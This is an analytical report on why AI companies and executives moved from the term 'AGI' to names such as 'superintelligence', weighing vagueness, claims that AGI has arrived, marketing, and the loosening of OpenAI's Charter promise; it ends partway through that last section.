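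Two months later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues proposed such a metric in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their co-authors included Eric Schmidt, whom Goldman had quoted that August as becoming less enthusiastic about AGI. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing and which Kahn calls the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

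They divide cognition into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They break each domain into narrower abilities and test these with tasks like those psychologists give people. Then they add up the scores, with each domain worth at most 10 points, so that 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult.

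GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%. The breakdown is more informative than the totals. In mathematics the score rose from 4 points to the full 10, and GPT-5 also got full marks for reading and writing. For storing long-term memories both models scored zero, because neither could retain what it learned from one conversation to the next without outside aids. That agrees with Altman's own reason for saying GPT-5 was not AGI. (Developers have released much stronger models since, so 57% says nothing about the systems of late 2026.)

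So AGI can be defined precisely enough to produce a score. Whether it is the right score depends largely on giving each ability equal weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but no fact about intelligence makes speed exactly as important as reasoning. If reasoning counted double and speed were left out, models' scores would change, and their ranking might too.

The total score can also be misleading. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, which sounds nearly human, but it would need to be told about the same project again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to look at the scores in every domain. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, since the missing points may be the hardest to gain.

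A model of human abilities also may not suit machines. Psychologists arrived at these domains by studying how test results vary together from one person to another. A machine's abilities may not group in the same way, and success on a test designed for people may not indicate the same underlying ability in a machine.

Google DeepMind's March 2026 proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoids the adding-up problem. Kahn reports that Legg and his co-authors drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test an AI system on each one and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. This would produce a profile of the system's abilities. They describe the profile of current models as "jagged" because these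 models do better than most people in mathematics or factual recall, but far worse than average people at learning from experience or understanding social situations. To count as AGI, a system would need to reach the human median in all ten faculties.

The amnesiac system scores 90% under the first rule but fails under the second, because strength in mathematics cannot make up for the missing memory. DeepMind's rule fits the word "general" better, but in March 2026 it still lacked many of the tests it needed. The researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for outsiders to design tests for the five faculties where existing ones were weakest.

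Even a complete set of tests would leave a deeper objection, which Amodei raised in a July 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether models' failure to keep learning was a serious flaw. Amodei asked him to imagine a Nobel Prize winner who could no longer read new textbooks or absorb new information. That would be a handicap, he said, but ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. If he is right, a system could transform medicine while failing both definitions, and the date it finally met them might matter to very few people.

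A test for AGI can also be precise but irrelevant. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, after Fridman asked whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Anyone can check a company's value, but Kahn found that few researchers accept building a $1 billion company as a test of general intelligence.

Tests can also go out of date quickly. Chollet and his collaborators launched ARC-AGI-3 that same month, with interactive puzzles whose goals the model has to discover, and no frontier model reached 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% in its standard set-up, but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

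These attempts weaken the claim that nobody can define AGI, but not the narrower claim that people who need to make a decision will usually learn more from the separate results than from a verdict on whether a system is AGI. A school choosing an AI tutor cares about reasoning and memory, and a biosecurity official cares about chemistry and biology. The verdict is useful mainly to someone who has promised to do something when AGI arrives, as OpenAI had.

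### Why the complaint came in 2024 and 2025

These objections were years old. Ben Goertzel had conceded in 2013 that no real intelligence is totally general, and Karnofsky had wanted a different category by 2016. OpenAI's leaders still used the term freely in the following years, while the company raised billions of dollars, so vagueness alone may not explain why they later turned to other terms.

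*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a plausible reason for keeping a vague word. It draws on earlier research on technological hype, which found that broad promises attract researchers, investors and citizens who want different things, and that these promises survive changes of direction and new names. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin lacks this protection because everyone can see when it fails. The paper is theoretical and based on statements by AGI's promoters, and it does not measure how much investment the vagueness brought in. Its explanation also makes it harder to see why anyone would later complain about the vagueness.

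Altman's explanation was that the word had become too coarse "as we get closer". This is reasonable. While no system came anywhere near human ability across many fields, none qualified as AGI under any definition. By the end of 2024, whether a system qualified had started to depend on the definition used. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI employee considered AGI already achieved and thought o1 made this clearer, while Altman placed o1 on the second of five levels. In June 2025 Altman said that if he could go back a few years and show people the current ChatGPT, most of them would call it AGI.

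Altman had been criticizing the term AGI for nine months before his CNBC remark in August, so the dates do not support the less flattering explanation that his complaint began with GPT-5's disappointing reception. The remark came in the same week as the launch, which some critics called incremental, and Goldman contrasts it with his confidence in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But he had called the yes-or-no question too coarse in November 2024 and the term less useful in December. Around the time of his confident January post, he told Bloomberg that AGI "has become a very sloppy term", as Kahn notes. He called it weakly defined in February and said in June that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter". GPT-5's reception gave him a reason to repeat the point in August and may explain why reporters paid attention to it then.

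Amodei's objection also predates GPT-5, and he applied it more consistently. In the July 2025 interview, he called both "AGI" and "superintelligence" "totally meaningless" and said he never used either in public.

At the Snowflake conference, Altman said that whether people declare "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028, or "superintelligence victory" in 2028, 2030 or 2032, matters far less than the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress (AI Magazine). Eight days later, he published the post that called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. The vagueness of "AGI" can explain his impatience with the term, but not why he chose "superintelligence" instead. OpenAI's mission still named AGI a year later.

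## The case that the goal moved because AGI is near or already behind us

Altman called AGI a vague term, but he also gave another reason to move on from it, that OpenAI was about to reach AGI or already had. That reason would be enough to explain the turn to superintelligence, because a company that has met its goal needs a new one.

### Altman's claims, from January 2025 to July 2026

In *Reflections*, in January 2025, Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, not that it had built it. Rumours then spread on X that OpenAI already had AGI in secret, partly because its employees had been posting teasers about new models. Two weeks after his post, Altman replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations "100x", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.

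In June, Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* with a bolder claim: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. As evidence, he cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. He called this use "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, but acknowledged that no system was yet updating its own code without people. He was more careful about AGI itself, implying only that the world had "something close to AGI".

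When GPT-5 launched that August, Altman told reporters it was "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but was "missing something quite important, or many things quite important", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. One of the missing things was continuous learning. Semafor reported that he also called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI".

Four months later, Altman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. In a Big Technology Podcast interview published on 18 December as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", then suggested a definition of superintelligence as the next thing to argue about. Only a week earlier, OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) had described the company as on "the path toward AGI".

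Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that in 2024 Altman predicted AGI within five years and expected it to pass with surprisingly little effect on society. His later claim is consistent with that prediction, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But the prediction is hard to check, because a world where AGI has quietly arrived may look much like one where it hasn't.

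By July 2026 Altman was telling another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, so he was claiming that AI had gone well past AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed this. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Russell pointed to Altman's own forecast that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

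### What changed between August and December 2025

OpenAI's models improved in those four months. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a newsletter's summary of the December interview, says that GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat human experts 74% of the time on OpenAI's own test of business tasks. But it adds that the models still could not notice a gap in their knowledge, learn overnight and come back better. Altman compared the memory of current systems to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

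The ability that GPT-5 lacked in August was still missing in December, but Altman had changed his standard. In August he judged GPT-5 against his own idea of AGI, whereas in December he described a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people thought AGI had arrived, and proposed that everyone else agree. His proposal isn't evidence that anyone built AGI, though it might be a sensible way to end a tiresome argument.

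In July, Amodei argued roughly that continuous learning matters less than it had seemed to, using the example of a Nobel Prize winner who can no longer learn. That position is defensible, but Altman did not take it in August.

Altman also said of AGI that "we never defined that", but OpenAI had defined it in its Charter. The 74% figure falls well short of showing that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as that definition requires. The figure counts ties as well as wins, and it comes from office tasks that, according to The AI Corner, take about an hour. Much paid work, such as nursing, building and driving, is not office work, and even an office job involves more than separate hour-long tasks.

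### Huang's three declarations

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI trains its models on, said more plainly than Altman, and more than once, that AGI had arrived. His first declaration of 2026 came in March and is recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. Fridman proposed what he called a "ridiculous definition" of AGI, an AI able to do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked how many years away that was. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

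Huang then narrowed this claim. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. An AI agent might make a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might fold soon afterwards. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman's definition began with doing Huang's job, which is running Nvidia, so by Huang's own account AI failed the first half of the test he had just said it passed.

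In August Huang was much less interested in the question. "For many tasks, we could say that we’ve already achieved AGI," he said on Nvidia's earnings call, calling such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* adds that he would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens" (tokens are the small units of text that models produce and customers pay for). The phrase "for many tasks" removes most of what "general" means. Chess computers and translation software had matched people at particular tasks for years without being called AGI.

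Less than two weeks later, on 6 September, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. This time he credited GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips and released three days before. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he did not mention the billion-dollar company again, though she credits that definition of AGI to Huang when it was Fridman's. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

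Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded at the launch. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That spring he had still placed AGI in the future, saying the debate over how far text models could go was settled because "it is going to go to AGI", as Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports. OpenAI's two most senior leaders therefore dated the arrival of AGI about nine months apart.

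### The measured progress

Test results are better evidence than any of these announcements. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for various tasks, and finds the length of task that an AI agent completes at least half the time. Shivam reports that this length rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. An agent that fails half of its twelve-hour tasks still needs supervision, but a year or two earlier there was little point in giving a model such a task.

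Some of the evidence comes from research done with AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. Anthropic ran this experiment on its own models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The company said that models remain far weaker at judging which goals to pursue.

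Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% in March 2026 to Astra's 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day in a second set-up, with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

The ARC Prize Foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. Its puzzles test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, which is one part of general intelligence. A high score is good evidence against the claim that language models could never do this, but an employer couldn't infer from it whether Astra could take over a project for six months. The two scores also show how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

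The best argument that AGI is behind us is that someone who had heard these results described in 2020 might well have called the system AGI. People who now deny that AGI has arrived may be asking for more than they used to. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of this. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things an AI should be able to do before anyone calls it AGI, and Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence.

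Forrester has a point. Marcus's list is supposed to spell out what a well-educated adult can do, but Roytburg reports that it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any such adults could do, along with learning a new video game within hours, which most could. However, people have also lowered the standard. Altman asked for less in December than he had in August.

### Too vague to define, but already passed

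If "AGI" has no agreed meaning, nobody can show that AGI has arrived. Altman made both claims within a few sentences in December, when he said that nobody had defined AGI and that OpenAI had built it. They are compatible in only two cases. Either the speaker says which definition he is using, or AI has passed every reasonable definition, so that the choice no longer matters. Altman did not name a definition, and AI has not passed all of them:

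| Definition | What it requires | Where AI stood by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2025 | Tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields | Leading models meet it on most readings |
| Fridman, March 2026 | Starts, grows and runs a company worth over $1 billion | Huang thinks a short-lived one is possible, but there is no known example |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Works with high autonomy and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No published test shows this |
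| Altman, August 2025 | Keeps learning by itself after release | Bostrom said in July 2026 that current systems still could not |
| Google DeepMind, March 2026 | Reaches the human median in all ten mental faculties | Models were far below average in some faculties that March |

Bostrom and the DeepMind researchers described models older than Astra, so the last two rows could change once someone runs the tests on newer systems.

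The most plausible way to reconcile the two claims is that AGI was always a range, and AI systems are crossing it unevenly. Adulthood is similar. In the United States, a 19-year-old can vote and sign a contract but cannot buy beer, so whether she counts as an adult depends on the standard used. By the time she is thirty, nobody disputes that she is one. On this view, Altman was right about the fuzzy period but wrong to say that AGI had already passed, because a system that meets only the easier definitions is still within that range.

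The economist Basil Halperin, for example, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", although he finds the models astounding. He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The need for supervision might count as a minor nuisance under Altman's February 2025 definition, but the Charter's definition requires high autonomy.

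Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so both should push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on data centres. But he cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

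Investors can be wrong. Growth also depends on cost and adoption, not just on what AI can do, so interest rates are a better test of transformative AI than of AGI. Altman allowed for this distinction when he said that AGI had not changed the world that much.

The idea that AGI is near explains the new vocabulary better than the idea that it has already been built. Altman turned to superintelligence in January 2025, the same month he denied having built AGI. OpenAI had treated superintelligence as the stage after AGI since 2023, so it made sense to discuss that stage more as AGI seemed to get closer. But Google DeepMind could see the same progress and did not rename its goal. Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", two months after his company offered prizes for better tests of AGI.

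The launch of Astra fits even less well with the idea that companies stopped using the term "AGI" because they had reached the goal. When OpenAI's president came to believe that AGI had arrived, the company welcomed its customers to "the AGI era".

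## The case that the new names are marketing

OpenAI's "AGI era" slogan makes sense if companies choose whichever word is most effective with their audience. On this view, the choice depends little on whether "AGI" is a vague term or whether AGI has already arrived. "AGI" helped to sell Astra in September 2026, and "superintelligence" suited other companies and audiences.

Several critics have called the new names marketing. Milmo and Kerr, in *‘It’s missing something’*, quote David Bader, who directs the data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. He said in August 2025 that the rush to claim superintelligence "reflects more about competitive positioning than actual technical breakthroughs", and warned of "marketing narratives designed to attract talent and investment". Siegler had written a month earlier that without concrete definitions "it's all just marketing anyway".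 In October 2026, after the US government renamed AI "super intelligence", the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said developers had every interest in such a name but that it was "just marketing", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*

The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025, reposted by Digitpatrox) makes a different marketing argument. It claims that the new names mean essentially the same thing as AGI, and that companies want them because "AGI" now has negative associations and a less loaded name is easier to sell. It says AI companies spent years describing how the technology might destroy everything, which was good publicity at first because it made their work sound important, but the public later soured on it.

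The critics disagree about what the new names do. Bader and Domingos think "superintelligence" makes AI sound more impressive, while The Verge says the replacements make it sound less frightening. A company might want both effects, since investors and recruits may want ambition and the public may want reassurance.

### Investors

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best evidence that the label appeals to investors, because the company has shown outsiders little else. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays an early 2025 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that SSI was raising about $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation. Its valuation had been $5 billion the previous September. SSI had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement. It had said it would release no product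 until it had built superintelligence.

Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI on 27 July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) still described SSI as "a lab with no product". The companies did not disclose the amount. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* relays a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that it was several billion dollars. The Insider adds that SSI had already raised more than $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion in April 2025. A month after the Nvidia deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion, which is consistent with the unnamed source's figure.

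Investors can rationally pay this much for a company with nothing to sell if its success would be valuable enough. Suppose an investor gives SSI a 1% chance of success and expects it to be worthless otherwise. A valuation of $30 billion then makes sense only if success would be worth at least $3 trillion. A machine that outperforms experts in nearly every field might be worth that much, but a slightly better chatbot would not. James Cham, a partner at an investment firm that had not backed SSI, called investing in it "super-high risk" but said that backers might be part of "someone who is changing the world".

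The name "Safe Superintelligence" describes the bet the company is offering investors. But "AGI" implies a similarly large payoff, and OpenAI raised far more money under that name. In April 2025, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. The round was about twenty times what SSI had been raising earlier in the year. The comparison is unfair to SSI, because OpenAI already had a hugely popular product, but it shows that the word "AGI" was not driving investors away.

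SSI's investors may also have been paying for its founder. JNS calls Ilya Sutskever the primary reason for the investment, and Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) gives the same explanation for the company's valuation of about $32 billion without a product or public demonstration. Exame adds that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after SSI gave it "rare access" to its secret research, so Nvidia had more to go on than a name. A start-up with "superintelligence" in its name and an unknown founder would be a better test of the word's value.

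Professional investors can also write their own definitions of AGI. Aaron Rosenberg of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures told Milmo and Kerr that AGI was within reach in five years if it meant performing at the 80th percentile of people in 80% of economically relevant digital tasks. An investor who has worked out such a standard is unlikely to pay more because a company says "superintelligence" instead of "AGI".

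The word "superintelligence" may even put off investors who expect results soon. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that markets reward execution, not vague "someday superintelligence" narratives. A venture capital fund can wait ten years for one enormous success, but many of Meta's shareholders want to know what its AI spending will earn next year.

### Recruits

Meta had good reason to make its AI work sound more exciting in 2025. Siegler writes that its Llama models had stumbled and that Mark Zuckerberg was rebooting the company's AI efforts around superintelligence, spending "whatever it takes" to get the new lab up to speed. Without the best models to attract researchers, Meta could still offer them a new laboratory, a bigger goal and a lot of money.

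Meta offered all of these at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the name contributed. The case of Daniel Gross, one of Meta's best-known recruits, suggests that it contributed little. He was already running a company called Safe Superintelligence when Meta hired him, so he did not have to move to work on something called superintelligence.

SSI has not used its name much to attract recruits. JNS, citing the Journal's unnamed sources, reports that the company discourages employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn. Candidates interviewing in person must put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before they enter the office. Secrecy may attract some people, but a company that chose its name mainly as an advertisement would probably want its staff to display it.

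### Customers and a worried public

The softer names are the easiest to recognise as marketing. According to The Verge's article, in the copy on Digitpatrox, Microsoft's website for humanist superintelligence had the heading "Approachable Intelligence", soft colours, a sepia-style background, and paintings and photographs of nature. None of this helps define a research goal. Amazon likewise presented "useful general intelligence" as "practical AI that can actually do things for us". The Verge also interprets Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence as an answer to fears about jobs.

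Exame also gave this explanation in December 2025, writing that companies wanted to get away from public fear and from AGI's association with threats to humanity's existence. This explanation accounts quite well for the words "personal", "humanist" and "useful", but not for "superintelligence".

To many people, "superintelligence" is more alarming than "AGI". David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy group, says it refers to vastly superhuman AI that would be very difficult, if not impossible, to control, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* notes that safety advocates warn such systems could lead to human extinction. The Verge lists the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among the things that gave AGI a bad name. But that book is about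 the dangers of superintelligence, so a company that wanted to distance itself from the book would hardly adopt superintelligence as a goal.

A defender of the marketing explanation could reply that this is why Meta and Microsoft added adjectives. On this view, they wanted "superintelligence" to attract investors and recruits, and "personal" or "humanist" to reassure everyone else. The facts are consistent with this, but also with Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman meaning what they said about who should control the technology.

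"Superintelligence" might also help to sell products. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* points out that the word may lead people to think a chatbot knows better than they do and to check its answers less carefully. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for data centres, said in autumn 2026 that people should call these centres "superintelligence factories".

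Some sellers apply the idea to much narrower systems. Daniel Saks, whose company Landbase makes AI agents, told Goldman that the future lay in separate models with "superhuman performance in particular fields". Goldman's article calls these domain-specific "superintelligences". By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue was a superintelligence in 1997. The usage is convenient for companies whose tools do one job very well.

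There is less evidence that customers respond to the new names. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Stephanie Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and warned that demystifying AI might make it less appealing. A mysterious name might therefore help sales, but their finding is about how much people know, not about what companies call their products.

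"Powerful AI" is the hardest of the new names to explain as marketing, because it is plain and doesn't sound like a brand. Dario Amodei chose it to replace AGI, which he said he had "always thought of" as a marketing term. But The Verge observes that Anthropic "has no interest in seeming down-to-earth", and Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a much better slogan than "powerful AI". The plain name suggests that he wasn't relying on it to impress people, though he may still have wanted to impress them.

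### Strategic polysemy and deep hype

Academic critics have tried to explain how one word can benefit a company with several audiences at once. LaCroix and colleagues start from polysemy, where a word has two or more related meanings. Polysemy is normal and usually harmless, as when "paper" means either a material or an article. They call it strategic when people benefit from it, for example because different audiences hear different claims and the speaker can deny one of them.

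They focus on a form of this they call glosslighting, in which a speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition. Listeners still think of the familiar meaning, and if anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one.

Their example is the AI "agent". Ordinarily, an agent is someone who has goals, makes decisions and may be responsible for the results. In AI, it can be a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, runs the tools the model selects, and stops when it meets some condition. A company that advertises agents benefits when customers imagine something like a capable employee. If the program then makes an expensive mistake, the company can point out that it is only software running in a loop.

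LaCroix and colleagues do not think the speaker has to intend any of this. They use "strategic" to cover the foreseeable effects of ambiguous language and the institutional rewards for it, so a researcher who sincerely means only the technical sense can still be glosslighting. They still hold people responsible for continuing to use a word they can foresee will mislead. If they are right, a company may deserve criticism for saying "superintelligence" whatever its reasons were. But showing that a word is strategic in their sense does not show why anyone chose it.

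Their paper is a philosophical analysis of how research papers, companies and headlines use terms such as "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment". They did not interview the people who chose these terms, test how audiences understood them, or examine the move from AGI to superintelligence. In a table of hype-laden terms and more literal replacements, they translate "superintelligence" as "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory".

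Their idea of glosslighting applies better to Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" than to "superintelligence" alone. Glosslighting requires a modest technical meaning to fall back on. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is not modest, but "personal superintelligence" can be read modestly. In the interview that Siegler quotes, Zuckerberg said that people would direct some of it at grand problems, but that a lot of what they care about is "relatively simpler things in their lives". An investor could hear a promise of a machine far beyond any human mind, while a user could hear a promise of a very good assistant. If Meta delivered only the assistant, it could still say that it had kept its word, which would be useful to the company whether or not anyone there had planned the ambiguity.

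Belsunces Gonçalves has a theory about promises rather than words, which distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about a product or breakthrough, lasts a short time and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. It involves so many uncertainties that it is nearly impossible to check, which keeps attention and investment coming for much longer.

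The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI. Four concern what the technology is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. A battery company that promises a car with a 1,000-kilometre range by next year faces hardly any of these, and its investors will soon know whether it has succeeded.

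Belsunces Gonçalves relied on public statements by AGI's promoters, so the paper can show what they promised but not what they privately believed or how they decided what to say.

The paper is about AGI, so explaining the newer names requires extending its theory. One could argue that "AGI" stopped working as deep hype once the public could compare real models with it, and that "superintelligence" made the promise distant again. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 be the year that the AI industry stops crowing* also questions the industry's suggestion that researchers simply have more ambitious goals now.

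The dates are a problem for this extension. Altman began aiming at superintelligence in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 disappointed people. He had also given a rough date for superintelligence in September 2024, saying it might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years.

Belsunces Gonçalves answers that promoters use near dates to create urgency and distant ones to avoid accountability. That may be true, but if both near and distant predictions count as signs of deep hype, no prediction by Altman could count against the theory.

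Both theories also apply to the old name. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called AGI "purely a marketing term" in 2024, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes. Its *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI arriving soon is skewing many debates about how AI affects society. LaCroix and colleagues point out that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" itself in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. If "AGI" was already good marketing, critics have to explain why companies would give it up for another marketing term.

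### Whether usefulness explains the choice

According to the marketing explanation, a new name was useful to a company, and the company chose it for that reason. The first claim can be true without the second, just as a restaurant that moves because its lease has run out may get more customers at its new address.

None of the critics cites direct evidence of motive, such as an internal memo comparing possible names or testimony from someone who was present when the names were chosen. The next best evidence is who uses each name, when, and to what audience.

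Earnings calls are a good place to check whether the new names are marketing, because executives are speaking to investors. Tom's Guide, citing CNBC, reports that on the calls for the third quarter of 2026 Zuckerberg and Elon Musk said "super intelligence" instead of "AI", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still said "AI". Microsoft had had a superintelligence team for about a year by then, so the call was an obvious occasion for Satya Nadella to use the word if he thought it impressed investors.

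Zuckerberg and Musk made the switch about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to make it. Trump had also announced that the White House would regard anyone who still said "AI" as an enemy, according to cash.ch's *Trump will Bezeichnung KI in US-Dokumenten verbieten*. Tom's Guide mentions alignment with the White House, marketing and genuine conviction as possible motives for the switch, without choosing between them.

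Musk's timing suggests a political motive. He said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after someone on X asked whether he would follow Trump's suggestion. Zuckerberg's motive is harder to judge, because Meta had named its laboratory after superintelligence more than a year before the order. Altman said OpenAI would keep its name, as Business Today's *Trump Administration’s new website shifts AI narrative to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

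The case that the new name was marketing is strongest for Meta. It needed to recover from a setback and was recruiting heavily, and Zuckerberg repeatedly told his interviewer that personal superintelligence was different from what the other labs were doing. Distinguishing a product from its competitors is a basic part of marketing, although he may also have believed what he said. The case is weaker for Microsoft, even though it used nature photographs. Siegler suggests another possible motive, which is that a goal with a different name might have given Microsoft a way around the ban on AGI work in its contract with OpenAI.

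Sutskever's record suggests that he, at least, was not just looking for a name that would sell. He was leading colleagues in chants about AGI before he had a company of his own to promote. JNS reports that he said at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, "Our goal is to make a mankind-loving AGI." The name of his later company, Safe Superintelligence, expresses much the same hope in more conventional terms.

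OpenAI fits the marketing explanation least well. Three months after Altman named superintelligence as OpenAI's next aim, investors were still willing to fund its pursuit of AGI, so he had no obvious commercial need for a new term. OpenAI also went back to "AGI" when it was selling Astra.

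## The case that dropping AGI loosens earlier promises

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suspects a worse motive than marketing. After Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was not a super-useful term, Tegmark told Goldman that the remark was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while its models kept getting stronger, not a sign of scientific humility. He compared it to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. He thought it was smarter for AI companies to discuss AGI only in private meetings with investors.

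Legislators who cannot agree on what a drug is may put off banning any, which helps the salesman, but they can also ban cocaine by name without defining "drug". An AI law can likewise refer to particular abilities, or to the computing power a developer used, so that it applies whatever the developer calls its goal. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI asks for rules on "frontier" models, and such rules don't depend on agreement about AGI. OpenAI also did not avoid the term for long, and welcomed customers to the "AGI era" a year after Tegmark's remark. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a point in the same article that is easier to defend. He said that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous".

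It is easier to escape a promise this way than a law, because the company that made the promise usually also interprets it. Tegmark spoke only of regulation, but his charge extends to promises in three steps:

1. A company promises to do something costly when AGI is near.
2. The company stops treating AGI as an event that could meaningfully happen or be near.
3. Nobody at the company ever declares that the condition has been met, so the promise never takes effect.

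Suppose a restaurant owner promises her cook a share of the profits once the business is "established". After ten good years, she says that "established" is not a very useful word. She has not broken her promise, but the cook still has no share.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The obvious candidate is a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

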